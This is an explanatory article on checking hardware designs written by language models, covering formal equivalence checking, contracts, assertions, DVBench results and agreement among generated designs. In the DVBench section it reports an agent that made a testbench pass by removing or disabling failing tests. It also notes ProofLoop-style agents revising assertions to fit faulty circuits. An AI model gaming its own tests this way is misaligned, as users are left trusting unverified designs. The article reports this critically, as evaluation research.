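A solver can fail to reach an answer on a circuit that does arithmetic, even one without registers. Equivalence checking is usually very hard for circuits with many multipliers and adders, according to *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*. In a multiplier, a bit near the middle of the product depends on a large share of the input bits through long chains of additions. Two correct multipliers may also do these additions in different orders, so few of their internal signals match.

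When internal signals in the two designs match, a tool can split the equivalence proof into smaller ones. It simulates both designs, looks for pairs of signals that always seem to agree, proves that each pair is equal, and uses those results in later proofs. *RTLREX* (2026), a system that reconstructs readable RTL from a netlist, uses a language model to help find these matches. A bad suggestion can't make the proof wrong, because a solver has to prove each match.

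A proof attempt that runs out of time is inconclusive. If the solver finds no counterexample in an hour, one may still exist.

The tools can also be wrong. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial tools that compare RTL with programs in SystemC, a hardware library for C++. They generated random programs that each take no input and always return the same number, then had each tool compare the program with a Verilog module that outputs that number. Any answer other than "equivalent" suggested a bug. When a tool reported that the program returned a different number, they put that number in the Verilog module to see if the tool would then report the two as equivalent.

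They found 16 bugs, and the vendors have confirmed 12. In nine of the 16, the tool reported equivalence when it should not have. One tool accepted 252 as the result of a conversion that should give 255. Each bug needed a combination of two or three language features, which may be why the vendors' own tests had missed them. A user who gets a false "equivalent" has no reason to look further, but the experiment used tiny artificial programs, so it doesn't show how often false results occur with real designs.

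A SAT solver can record its reasoning for a separate program to check, as some solvers do in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). This reduces the need to trust the solver, but the check doesn't cover the translation of the circuit into a formula. That translation also simplifies the hardware. In SBY's single-clock mode, for example, all registers update at the same moment, so the tool can't detect a fault in how signals pass between parts of the circuit that run on different clocks.

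### A C program as the reference

Some researchers have language models write circuits and use a formal tool to check them. This research is still at an early stage for equivalence checking, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026). In the most common setup, the model writes a design and the tool either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, in which case the model tries again.

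*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a C program as the reference. Chip companies often write such programs anyway to define what a circuit should compute. A compiler splits the program into functions and identifies which depend on others. A language model then writes a hardware module for each function, starting with those that depend on no others. It also writes a harness, a short file that gives the function and the module the same inputs and asserts that their outputs match. An equivalence checker either proves that they match or returns a counterexample, and the model gets up to 20 rounds of repair.

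They tried this on 23 floating-point modules, with 20 runs for each. GPT-5 wrote the designs, and GPT-4.1 made the first repairs. On the first attempt, between 5% and 95% of runs passed the equivalence check, depending on the module. After repairs, 15 modules passed in every run and the other eight passed in 70% to 95% of runs. The two lowest rates, 70% and 80%, were for circuits that spread a calculation over several clock cycles.

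The largest designs, an adder and a subtractor for 16-bit floating-point numbers, each had about 1,130 lines of RTL. The adder's reported success rate of 100% is only for its top module, once all the modules below it are finished. Two of those lower modules succeeded in 85% and 95% of runs, so the chance of completing the whole adder is at most about 81%. That is still much better than having the model write and repair the adder as a single design, which never succeeded.

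Without counterexamples, the final success rate on one module fell from 95% to 55%. The finished circuits were less efficient than an engineer's, though. The 8-bit multiplier was 37% larger than the manual design and took 85% longer to produce a result.

Most of these circuits are narrow enough to test exhaustively. Two 8-bit numbers have 65,536 possible combinations, and a simulator testing 100,000 per second could try them all in under a second. Two 16-bit numbers would take about 12 hours, assuming no other inputs. For the versions without registers, exhaustive simulation would give the same certainty as the proof. The proof would be more valuable for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, but these are harder for a solver, and Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test them.

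The researchers took the C code for the 16-bit circuits from SoftFloat, a public library from Berkeley, and cleaned it up by hand. They wrote the C code for the 8-bit format, HiFloat8, themselves. An ordinary programmer can run a C program and compare its answers with worked examples, which is much easier than judging RTL. But the programmer needs to know something about floating-point arithmetic to say what should happen with infinities or when a result is halfway between two representable numbers.

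Somebody should also read the harness, because the language model writes it from examples and a wrong assumption in it could exclude every case the proof was meant to check. The proof would then pass without showing anything about the circuit.

### Refining a formal contract

Li, Mandell and Pan's system works without a reference program. A language model first translates the English description into a contract, a formal statement of what the circuit must do. The contract is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The system then turns the contract into a program in small steps. At each step the model makes a design decision, and the system accepts it only if Dafny can prove that the result still satisfies the contract. Finally, fixed rules translate the program into RTL.

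The example computes the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers in registers `a` and `b`. The contract requires their greatest common divisor to stay the same. The model's solution is to subtract the smaller number from the larger at each tick. If the registers start at 12 and 18, they go to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 6. The greatest common divisor is 6 throughout, and when the registers are equal, they both contain the answer.

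A circuit that never changes its registers would satisfy this contract, just as the stuck counter satisfied its assertion. Li, Mandell and Pan left progress out of the contract to keep the example short. They prove it separately by showing that the sum of the registers falls at every tick until the registers are equal, in this case from 30 to 18 to 12. Because a sum of positive whole numbers can't fall forever, the circuit must finish.

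The proofs made little difference to benchmark scores. On the 210 tasks that Li, Mandell and Pan considered free of defects, the system solved 201 with Gemini 4 Argon, while the same model solved 200 with a single request per task. The advantage is that every design the system completes provably satisfies its contract. The system's designs passed none of the nine tasks whose tests contradict the description, which is the right result for a user who wanted the design described.

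Two of the system's failures involved latches, which it doesn't support. The paper does not explain the rest, which could be due to wrong contracts or to searches that never found a design.

The language model writes the contract, so Li, Mandell and Pan added several checks. Dafny checks for contradictions and for outputs that the contract leaves unconstrained. A language model also compares an English translation of the contract with the original description. An engineer can then review and correct the contract, and the researchers acknowledge that their system still relies on such engineers. The contract is short, and each clause refers to the requirement it came from, but reading it takes some knowledge of formal logic. A beginner could read the English translation instead, but would have to trust that it is accurate.

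The proof covers the Dafny program but not the rules that translate it into RTL. A mistake in those rules could produce a faulty circuit from a correct program.

### Assertions before the design

In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) have a language model read the description of a design and write about 18 assertions per task. The model translates the assertions into plain English and adds them to the description as extra requirements. It then writes the design, and a formal tool checks the design against the assertions. If an assertion fails, the model uses the counterexample to decide whether the design, the description or the assertion is wrong, and corrects it.

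One of their examples is a divider, with an added requirement that the dividend must equal the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder. Alone, this would allow 17 ÷ 5 to give a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 17. A second requirement is that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor, which alone would allow a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 0. Together, the two requirements allow only a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Neither covers division by zero, so the user still has to decide what the circuit should do in that case.

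An extra requirement can also cause a fault. For the divider, the model added a requirement that the operand widths match, then followed it too literally and cut off part of the remainder before subtracting. The formal check caught the error, and the model fixed it by widening the divisor instead.

The table shows pass@1, in per cent, for GPT-5.4, the model with the best results. The benchmarks' own tests determined the final grade, along with equivalence checks for the first two rows. The model's assertions did not count towards it.

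| Tasks | Original description | With added requirements | With added requirements and one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point unit (9 tasks) | 12.2 | 22.2 | 43.3 |
| OR1200 processor (38 tasks) | 31.6 | 45.9 | 62.6 |
| CVDP (76 tasks) | 56.9 | 72.8 | 75.8 |

The improvement is large, but more than half of the attempts at the floating-point tasks still failed. There were only nine of these tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable. Repair worked much better when the description already contained the extra requirements. For DeepSeek-V4 on the OR1200 tasks, repair raised the score from 12.2% to 18.1% with the original description and from 29.3% to 40.2% with the longer one.

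Tan and colleagues had the same model write both the assertions and the designs, so a single misreading can affect both. With DeepSeek-V4, about one assertion in five also checked nothing. The formal tool rejected 14% of the assertions for the floating-point unit and 9% of those for the processor. Of the rest, 8% and 11%, respectively, concerned situations that never arose in any run.

In the repair step, a model that has misunderstood the task may also change a correct assertion to suit a faulty design, and the design will then pass. Tan and colleagues don't report how many designs passed all their assertions but failed the final grading, which would be the most useful figure for someone who has no reference design.

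The English requirements are easier for a beginner to check than a Dafny contract or a C model of floating-point arithmetic. A beginner can confirm that dividing by 1 should return the original number, but will find it much harder to notice that a requirement is missing.

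## Can a model write the tests that expose its own mistakes?

The checks described so far all compare the design with something else, such as expected outputs, a reference model or a set of assertions. People who ask a language model for a circuit often ask it for these too. If the model gets the specification wrong, the same error can end up in both the design and the tests, and the tests will pass.

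For example, one open-source processor uses a queue that holds up to eight values and reports the count on a three-bit output called `usage`. Three bits can only count from 0 to 7, so a full queue reports 0, just as an empty one does. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DVBench* that a `usage` of 0 therefore doesn't prove that the queue is empty. If a language model overlooks this and treats 0 as "empty" in both its design and its reference model, both will identify a full queue as empty, and a test that compares them will report no error.

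Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the faults they examined to misreading the specification, not to poor knowledge of Verilog. A language model that mixes up two Verilog operators may still write a correct reference model in Python, but one that has misread the specification probably won't.

### When the design is wrong, the reference model usually is too

In the BEHAVE experiments from the section on benchmarks, each agent wrote a design and a reference model, and Wu and colleagues checked both against a hidden model. Their published percentages for Qwen3.8-27B on the 60 harder tasks imply these counts:

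| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design right | 31 | 2 |
| Design wrong | 3 | 24 |

Of the 27 wrong designs, 24 came with a wrong reference model, whereas about 12 would have if the two kinds of error were independent. After more training, the model got 45 designs right, but 14 of the 15 wrong ones still came with a wrong reference model.

The user could have noticed some of the 24 faults, because two wrong answers can disagree with each other and the grader also counts missing or broken files as wrong. Some tasks are also harder than others, for both the design and the reference model. Still, the reference model was least reliable on the tasks where the user most needed it.

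Research on ordinary software shows more directly that tests can repeat the code's faults. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests that language models wrote after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than tests they wrote independently. The tests matched what the faulty code did, so the code passed them.

### DVBench: 20 complete successes in 95 tasks

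Earlier benchmarks graded the parts of a tester's job separately. *FIXME*, by Wan, Wong and colleagues, divided 747 tasks among understanding specifications, writing reference models, writing testbenches, writing assertions and debugging RTL. A model could do well on each part and still fail to produce a useful testbench. DVBench, from November 2026, tests an agent on the whole job.

Its 95 designs come from public repositories and range from 142 to 22,722 lines of RTL. The agent receives the specification and a list of inputs and outputs, but never sees the RTL. It writes a list of features to check, a test plan, a reference model and a testbench. The testbench uses the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard framework in the chip industry. The agent has up to 300 turns, during which it can run its testbench on the hidden golden design and read the errors.

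Specialists prepared ten mutants for each design, and made sure that some permitted input exposes each one. For example, one mutant of a queue might drop a value that equals the previous one, so a test has to send the same value twice to notice. The agent never sees the mutants. It succeeds on a task only if it meets all five conditions:

- The testbench compiles.
- It accepts the golden design in three runs with different random seeds.
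- It detects all ten mutants.
- The reference model predicts the golden design's outputs exactly on hidden input sequences.
- Line, condition, branch and toggle coverage each reach at least 90%.

The table shows how many of the 95 tasks met each condition for five of the 13 combinations of agent program and model.

| Agent program and model | Compiles | Accepts golden design | Detects all mutants | Exact reference model | Coverage | All five |
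|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 95 | 90 | 53 | 67 | 35 | 20 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 95 | 90 | 50 | 67 | 34 | 19 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 89 | 41 | 68 | 34 | 16 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95 | 92 | 44 | 56 | 28 | 14 |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.3 | 68 | 39 | 8 | 40 | 14 | 4 |

Codex with GPT-6 Astra did best. All its testbenches compiled and 94.74% accepted the golden design, but only 55.79% detected every mutant and 21.05% met all five conditions. The differences among the top few combinations are small enough to be due to chance.

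The 21.05% understates the agent's ability. Its testbenches detected 85.79% of the mutants on average. The coverage condition excluded the most tasks, and the agent had to meet it without seeing the RTL or a coverage report. The specialists' own testbenches exceeded 90% coverage on every task, so the target was achievable, but an engineer would normally know which lines the tests had missed. Without the coverage condition, the best agent could have passed as many as 48 tasks, depending on how the other conditions overlap.

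High coverage didn't guarantee good tests either. Of the 35 tasks that met the coverage condition, 25 had testbenches that detected all ten mutants and 29 had exact reference models.

DVBench's closest measure of shared errors comes from the reference models. Of the 90 testbenches that accepted the golden design, 26 (29%) relied on a reference model that made wrong predictions on the hidden inputs. The agent had chosen its own test inputs, and on those inputs its reference model happened to agree with the correct circuit, so the testbench passed even though the agent had misunderstood the design.

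A beginner with a generated circuit is in a worse position than these agents. When an agent's reference model did not match the golden design during the 300 turns, the error had to be in the agent's own work. The beginner has no golden design, so a mismatch could mean that either the circuit or the reference model is wrong.

### Tests that can't tell a right circuit from a wrong one

One DVBench task is a network filter. Every Ethernet frame, the unit of data on a wired local network, has a 16-bit field called the EtherType that identifies its contents. The filter has to accept the value 0800 (in hexadecimal), which stands for the internet protocol IPv4. The agent tested several values that the filter should reject, but none that would reveal a fault in the last bit. Such a fault might look like this:

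```verilog
assign is_ipv4 = (ethertype == 16'h0800);         // correct
assign is_ipv4 = (ethertype[15:1] == 15'h0400);   // ignores the last bit
```

The faulty line compares only the first 15 bits, so it also accepts 0801:

| EtherType | Correct filter | Faulty filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0800 | accepts | accepts |
| 0806 | rejects | rejects |
| 86DD | rejects | rejects |
| 0801 | rejects | accepts |

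Only the last row reveals the fault, and random inputs would rarely include it. A discriminating test makes the correct circuit and a plausible wrong one give different outputs.

The same agent's tests had a similar gap for 32-bit addresses. If the filter should respond to 192.168.1.10, a good test also includes 10.0.1.10, which has the same last 16 bits. A filter that compares only those bits would respond to both.

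Another task shows why timing matters. On many buses, the sender puts data on the wires and sets a signal called `valid` to 1, and the receiver sets `ready` to 1 when it can take the data. The transfer, called a handshake, happens at the clock tick when both signals are 1. The sender may then change the data, so a receiver that needs it later has to store a copy. A faulty receiver might instead read the wires again, when they could hold different data.

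The agent's testbench kept the address and data unchanged after the handshake until the circuit had confirmed the write. With the data held still, the stored copy and the wires always match. In the following example, the handshake happens at tick 1 and the receiver uses the data at tick 3:

| Test | Data at tick 1 | Data at tick 2 | Data at tick 3 | Correct circuit writes | Faulty circuit writes |
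|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data held still | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Data changed after the handshake | 7 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 99 |

A million writes of the first kind would not expose the fault, whatever values they used. One write of the second kind would.

Such a testbench can look convincing. For the queue from the start of this section, GPT-6 Astra's testbench made 16,423 observations without an error in its final practice run. Its reference model was exact and it met all four coverage thresholds, yet it detected only four of the ten mutants. It changed the queue's inputs only when the clock was falling or low, so it could not catch a mutant that wrongly let new data through while the clock was high.

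### Why the best agent failed

Qian and colleagues examined 50 unsuccessful runs by Codex with GPT-6 Astra and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Tests did not separate correct and faulty behaviour at a boundary | 13 |
| Tests missed interactions between transactions | 11 |
| Tests missed faults in timing or reset | 11 |
| Reference model wrong about starting or unknown values | 7 |
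| Reference model wrong about function or timing | 6 |
| Simulation took too long | 2 |

The tests were insufficient in 35 of the 50 runs (70%), and the reference model was wrong in 13 (26%). Qian and colleagues selected these runs from an earlier snapshot of the evaluation, so the percentages may not hold for all the failures in the final results.

The breakdown probably also understates how often misreadings would matter to a beginner. The agents could find some of their misreadings by running their tests against the golden design, but this didn't reveal tests they had never thought of, so we would expect missing tests to account for most of the remaining failures. More misreadings would go undetected for a beginner who has no golden design.

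An agent can also get a testbench to pass by removing the tests that fail. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was testing the part of a processor that decides which instructions to fetch next. Its reference model repeatedly disagreed with the golden design when the processor had to recover from a wrong guess. The testbench passed after the agent removed these cases from one part of the test, but the errors came back when it later changed the random inputs. The agent then restored an earlier version and turned off wrong guesses for a period after reset, and the testbench passed again. After 253 turns and almost 99 million tokens, the reference model was still wrong at 1,888 of 24,561 hidden comparison points.

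The published account doesn't show whether the agent meant to hide the problem. But a user who saw only the final passing result would not know which tests were missing. It is worth asking for a list of every test the agent removed or weakened, with the reason for each change.

### Assertions are easier to translate than to choose

A model can also write assertions for a formal tool to prove. Researchers check whether the tool can parse each assertion, whether the assertion is true of a golden design (one trusted to be correct), and how many mutants (copies of the design with a deliberate fault) violate at least one assertion that passed the first two checks. Only the last measure shows whether the assertions can find faults, since an assertion that `cnt` equals itself passes the first two.

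FVEval, a benchmark from 2025, mostly tested the easier skills. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* lists 571 cases: 79 properties that experts had described in English, 300 synthetic descriptions, and 192 generated designs for which the model had to write assertions. In the first two groups, which make up 379 of the cases, the model only had to translate a description of what to check, not decide what to check.

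Current models are fairly good at this translation. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the synthetic descriptions, 91.1% of the agent's assertions were fully equivalent to the reference answers, compared with 86.9% for the model alone. On the experts' descriptions, the agent scored 78.1% and the model alone scored 82.2%, a difference of only about three assertions.

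The results are much worse when a model has to read a whole specification and decide what to assert. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, mostly from 2025, on 83 real designs with at least 200 lines of RTL, and made 20 mutants of each design. In a typical run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 38 valid assertions per design, of which the tool proved 21 on the golden design. Those 21 caught only 11.7% of the mutants, the best result of the six models. Combining the assertions from three runs gave a best result of 18.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

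Many of the proven assertions were shallow. Those from Sonnet 4.5 were connected to 66% of the logic in the designs, but their proofs depended on only 23% of it. For example, an assertion that two status signals are never both 1 may be provable from the last few gates, without using the logic that decides when each signal should be 1.

ChipOmni's agent did better than its underlying model on the same benchmark, but most mutants still escaped:

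| Measure on AssertLLM2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | With ChipOmni |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| Proven on the golden design | 54.7% | 57.8% |
| False on the golden design | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Mutants caught | 10.2% | 18.3% |

The third row matters most to someone without a golden design. If a third of the assertions are false even for a correct circuit, a beginner who runs 30 of them on a perfect design can expect about ten failures. On a faulty design, any failures that reveal a fault will be mixed in with false alarms like these, and telling them apart requires knowing what the circuit should do.

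The 18.3% isn't comparable to the 85.79% of mutants that the best agent's testbenches detected in DVBench, because the designs, mutants and models were different and the DVBench agents could practise on the golden design. A testbench with a reference model can also compare every output, whereas a set of assertions checks only the properties somebody thought to state.

### Scores that count agreement with the design as success

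*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) reports much higher scores for ProofLoop, an agent presented in April 2026. On the 192 generated designs from FVEval, 93.7% of its output had valid syntax and 82.0% was functionally correct. The same model without tools scored 78.3% and 43.2%. Models from around 2024 had scored at most about 18% on one half of these designs and 43% on the other in a single attempt, while ProofLoop scored 41% and 86%.

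"Functionally correct" here means that a formal tool proved the assertion on the design it was written for. ProofLoop reads the RTL, writes an assertion and tries to prove it. If the proof fails, the agent revises the assertion and may change its conditions to match how the circuit behaves. This is reasonable on a benchmark whose scoring assumes the design is right, but the wrong way to look for faults in a generated design.

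For example, a good first assertion for the decimal counter that wrongly reaches 10 is `cnt <= 9`, which fails. An agent that revises assertions to fit the circuit could change it to `cnt <= 10`, which the tool would prove. That change would raise the score and remove the only evidence of the fault.

ProofLoop often failed to make such repairs. Of the 101 specifications whose first assertions were false, only 20 ended up with fully proven assertions, whereas ProofLoop fixed 59.3% of syntax errors. Mashnoor and colleagues treat the low figure as a weakness, but if the design were faulty, some of the remaining failures would alert the user to the fault. The experiment used no mutants, so it doesn't show how many faults the assertions would catch.

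In *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote testbenches for nine designs. On average, 80.9% of the tests that ran passed on the clean RTL. The researchers inserted no faults, so a test that checks nothing would count as a success.

One of the nine designs was an encryption circuit. All the tests that ran on it passed, but they covered only 37% of its lines and mostly read and wrote its control registers. A test of the encryption itself has to load a key and some data, start the circuit, wait for it to finish and read the result. The 100% pass rate is therefore very weak evidence that the circuit encrypts correctly.

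A higher pass rate can go with weaker testing. On a message authentication circuit, 73% of Qwen2.5-Coder's tests passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, but Claude's tests covered 61.3% of the lines of code and Qwen's only 39.5%.

AgentDV guards against some shared errors by taking the expected values of control registers from a machine-readable table that comes with the design, rather than from the language model. This works only for behaviour that the table describes, and someone who has just requested a new circuit in plain English has no such table.

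### Hidden tests and fresh tests

Keeping the final tests hidden stops an agent from fitting its work to them, as the HORIZON agent could have done. Writing new tests after the code seems finished also helps. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026), an agent extended programs that check network configurations and repaired its code until every existing test passed. A test generator then read the code and looked for situations the tests had not covered. In every run, it found some in which the code failed.

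When a test generator stops finding failures, there may still be bugs that its tests don't catch. Someone also has to write the hidden tests, and a beginner who could write good ones would have less need for tests from the model.

Generating test inputs doesn't require understanding the design, so a tool can do it. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna develop circuits using the input generator from BEHAVE's grader instead of its own testbench. More of its designs were correct, and the work cost less. This should help with the kind of gap behind 70% of the failures in the DVBench sample. It doesn't help with a shared misreading, because the expected outputs still come from the agent's own reference model.

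### Separate authors

A test author who never sees the design can't copy its faults into the tests. A user can get part of this benefit by opening a new conversation and supplying only the specification and the names of the inputs and outputs. Software tests written after faulty code have a low detection rate, which supports this separation. However, according to the survey, assertions written before the RTL exists are harder to match to actual signals and clock ticks.

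AssertLLM2 tested this trade-off by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification together with RTL that contained five faults. On a cipher and a signal-processing circuit, seeing the faulty code helped the model write assertions that caught the faults. On two larger designs, one of them a processor, it caught far fewer, apparently because it followed the faulty code instead of the specification. So showing a model the code can help it find a fault in a small circuit, but the user can't know in advance whether the code will help or mislead it.

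A new conversation with the same model is only partly independent of the first. The model can't copy its earlier code, but it may read an ambiguous sentence the same way because its training is the same. BEHAVE separates the work like this when it creates training tasks. One copy of the model writes a reference program, another writes its own from the specification alone, and a reviewer compares them. Wu and colleagues don't report how many errors this catches.

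When the tests and the code disagree, somebody has to decide which is wrong. *RefEvo* (2026), a system that writes reference models, found that many apparent failures came from wrong checks rather than wrong models. Failures fell significantly when the system could revise both, and it reached a 95% pass rate with its best language models. But the DVBench agent that turned off its difficult tests could also revise both. The specification should settle the disagreement, because a revision that only makes the error disappear doesn't show whether the test or the code was wrong.

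### Should a person review the list of features?

A feature list is much easier to read than a testbench. DVBench's specialists listed four features for the queue: reset and flush empty it, it holds eight values, values come out in the order they went in, and a value sent to an empty queue appears at the output immediately. A beginner can compare this list with what they wanted and may notice that a feature is missing.

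The best models' feature lists are already fairly complete, however. Codex with GPT-6 Astra averaged 94 out of 100 for its feature lists, on a measure that combines correctness and completeness, but only 77 for its test plans. Another language model did the scoring, using specialists' answers and rules. The test plans, where Codex did worse, are also harder for a beginner to review. A feature can be as simple as "the queue reports when it is full", but a test plan also has to specify how to fill the queue, which operations to try at the same time, and at which tick to read the output. The queue testbench that missed six mutants failed because of when it changed its inputs, which nobody would notice from the feature list.

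Combinations that wrote better documents tended to succeed more often in DVBench. Across the 13 combinations, the correlation with overall success was 0.86 for feature lists and 0.89 for test plans (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Without the three that used GLM 5.3, by far the weakest model, the correlations fall to about 0.67 and 0.80. Stronger models may be better at both jobs, so correcting the documents might not improve the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43 for its test plans and completed 16 tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol in the OpenCode program scored 78 but completed 15.

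No experiment covered here measures how many more faults a testbench catches after a person corrects its feature list. The closest evidence comes from software. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that models caught more faults when they derived expected results from a written specification, but people still had to check those results. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also concludes that a human is still needed to write a correct specification.

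A second model could review the specification instead, but it may raise many false alarms. In *SpecRead* (2026), a small open model answered 33.7% of 383 questions about hardware specifications correctly. It reported contradictions in 51.2% of passages that had none, and objected to every correct circuit included as a control. *SpecRead* does not claim that larger models have the same weaknesses.

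A reviewer can also ask for examples at the limits of each feature. Someone who doesn't know Verilog can still ask what `usage` will show when the queue holds eight values. If the model answers "8", that number can't fit in three bits. If it answers "0", the reviewer can ask how the circuit tells a full queue from an empty one, then request a test that fills the queue and checks this.

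## Does agreement between several generated answers show that they are right?

A user without a reference design can ask for the same circuit several times and compare the results. The user needs a way to tell whether two designs behave alike, but doesn't need expected outputs. If the designs differ, the user has a warning and usually an input that shows the difference. If they all agree, that is some evidence that they are right, but how strong it is depends on how often wrong designs are wrong in the same way.

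### What disagreement proves

Suppose the specification fixes the output for every permitted input. If two designs give different outputs for the same permitted input, at least one of them is wrong.

The argument fails if the specification doesn't cover every case. The edge detector's specification, for example, didn't cover an input that is already 1 during reset. If two versions differ in that case, this shows a gap in the specification, but neither version is necessarily wrong.

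Agreement proves nothing, because every design could contain the same mistake. It can still be evidence. Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, independently of the others, and two wrong designs behave identically with probability s. If two designs agree, the chance that they are right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² × s)

Suppose a single design has a 60% chance of being right (p), and two wrong designs have a 5% chance of matching (s). If two designs match, the chance that they are right rises from 60% to 98%. If s is 90% instead, it rises only to 71%. If s is 90% and the model usually gets the task wrong, so that p is 10%, two matching designs are right about 1% of the time. The user doesn't know p or s, so they can't tell which of these cases applies.

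### Comparing simulated outputs

The simplest comparison runs every design on the same inputs. *VRank* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a testbench with at least ten test cases. The testbench prints each design's outputs and contains no expected values, so the model can't get those wrong. VRank then groups designs with identical outputs and picks one from the largest group.

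They tried this on 50 GPT-4o designs for each of the 156 VerilogEval tasks:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs as at least one other design | 4,426 | 1,135 |
| No match, or failed to simulate | 6 | 2,233 |

A design that matched none of the 49 others was almost certainly wrong. A match was much weaker evidence that a design was right, since one in five matching designs was also wrong. But a design only had to match one other to count, and a large group of matching designs should be more trustworthy than a pair.

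Picking a design from the largest group that agreed raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.4% to 66.6%. In 113 tasks, at least one of the 50 designs was right, and the largest group was right in 107 of those tasks. In the other 43 tasks, every design was wrong, so voting could not have helped.

Voting also helps less when the specification is faulty. In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged the VerilogEval descriptions by removing details, making them vague or adding contradictions. For example, one description said that loading a register replaces rotating it, and later that the register must do both on the same tick. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate fell from 81.8% to 39.2%, and VRank's grouping raised it only to 41.6%.

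VClare can also ask a person for the right output on the first test case where the two top groups differ. The person has to know that output but doesn't have to read Verilog. This single answer raised the rate to 47.7%, a larger gain than the vote gave. The vote helped more on a second set of longer descriptions, for designs with several modules, where it raised the rate from 34.2% to 42.4%. A person's answer raised it further, to 49.8%.

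*SpecLens* (2026) has a language model turn such differences into extra constraints on the design, then checks whether new designs converge. Convergence is a risky goal because a wrong constraint could also make the designs converge.

### Comparing by proof

Equivalence checking can replace the simulation, so that two designs share a group only if a solver proves them equivalent.

The choice of test inputs can matter a great deal. Alvanaki and colleagues used testbenches from different language models to group the same set of designs. On tasks where the largest group contained designs from all four models they used, that group was right 84% of the time with a testbench from Gemini or GPT, but only 43% of the time with Claude's. When they used equivalence checking instead, it was right 95% of the time.

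Khosh Solat and colleagues asked a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, for eight designs per VerilogEval task. They used the free tool Yosys to check whether the eight were equivalent to each other, then graded each design with a separate equivalence check against the benchmark's reference.

| | All eight right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All equivalent | 44 | 3 |
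| Not all equivalent | 0 | 63 |

The bottom row follows from logic, since two designs that differ can't both match the reference. The experiment's real finding, in the top row, is that when all the designs agreed, they were right in 44 of 47 tasks (93.6%). With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 83% to 98%.

These results come from a research proposal dated 3 August 2026, and no later paper by the group seems to have appeared by early December. The proposal scores 110 of the 156 tasks. It lists 39 exclusions: 26 circuits with registers but no reset, six references that the tool could not process, four tasks for which no design compiled with the right ports, and three that failed the method's self-check. The solver apparently reached no answer on the remaining seven. Memorised VerilogEval solutions probably also increased the number of tasks where all eight designs were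 right.

In all three tasks where the designs agreed and failed, every design was wrong. One task was to design a circuit that negates a binary number of any length, one bit per clock tick. Starting from the lowest bit, the circuit can copy everything up to and including the first 1, then invert the rest. For example, the bits of 6 arrive as 0, 1, 1, 0 and leave as 0, 1, 0, 1, which is −6. All eight designs collected bits in a 32-bit register and negated the stored number. This can't work for numbers longer than 32 bits and doesn't produce the answer bit by bit.

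The largest group can also be wrong when the designs disagree. Another task asks for the eight bits of an input in reverse order, and five of the eight designs contained this line:

```verilog
assign out = {in[7], in[6], in[5], in[4], in[3], in[2], in[1], in[0]};
```

Verilog puts the first item in the braces at the highest position, so this line returns the input unchanged. A majority vote would have chosen it, but a user who treated any disagreement as a warning would have investigated further.

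Comparing the text of the designs is useless, because the median task had seven different texts among its eight designs, whether the designs were right or wrong. Different texts can describe the same circuit. For a task to count the 1s in a three-bit input, the solver proved this of a plain sum and an eight-line table.

VRank uses its own inputs, not the official test's three, and ten random inputs would have revealed a difference between the two air-quality designs about 84% of the time. Khosh Solat and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that VRank can't detect faults like the one in the air-quality module because two designs that pass a test necessarily agree on it. Proof matters most for faults that show on very few inputs.

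Harder tasks may produce more false agreement. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports how often all of a model's programs for a software task behave the same and are wrong. This happened on just over 3% of the tasks in HumanEval, an easy benchmark, but on 18% to 32% of those in LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems. The comparable figure for the Verilog experiment is 3 of 110 tasks, or 2.7%.

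### Nine models with the same mistake

Different models can also share an error. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. One ResBench task asks for a circuit that computes it. Khosh Solat and colleagues looked at attempts by nine models, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Codestral, and found 23 designs that compiled but failed the test. Of these, 22 computed exactly the same wrong function:

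```verilog
assign out = (in_0 > 16'd0) ? in_0 : 16'd0;   // wrong
assign out = (in_0 > 0)     ? in_0 : 0;       // right
```

The constant `16'd0` is unsigned, which makes the whole comparison unsigned, as in the earlier temperature example. The circuit therefore treats −5 as a large positive number and outputs −5 instead of 0. It returns every other input unchanged too.

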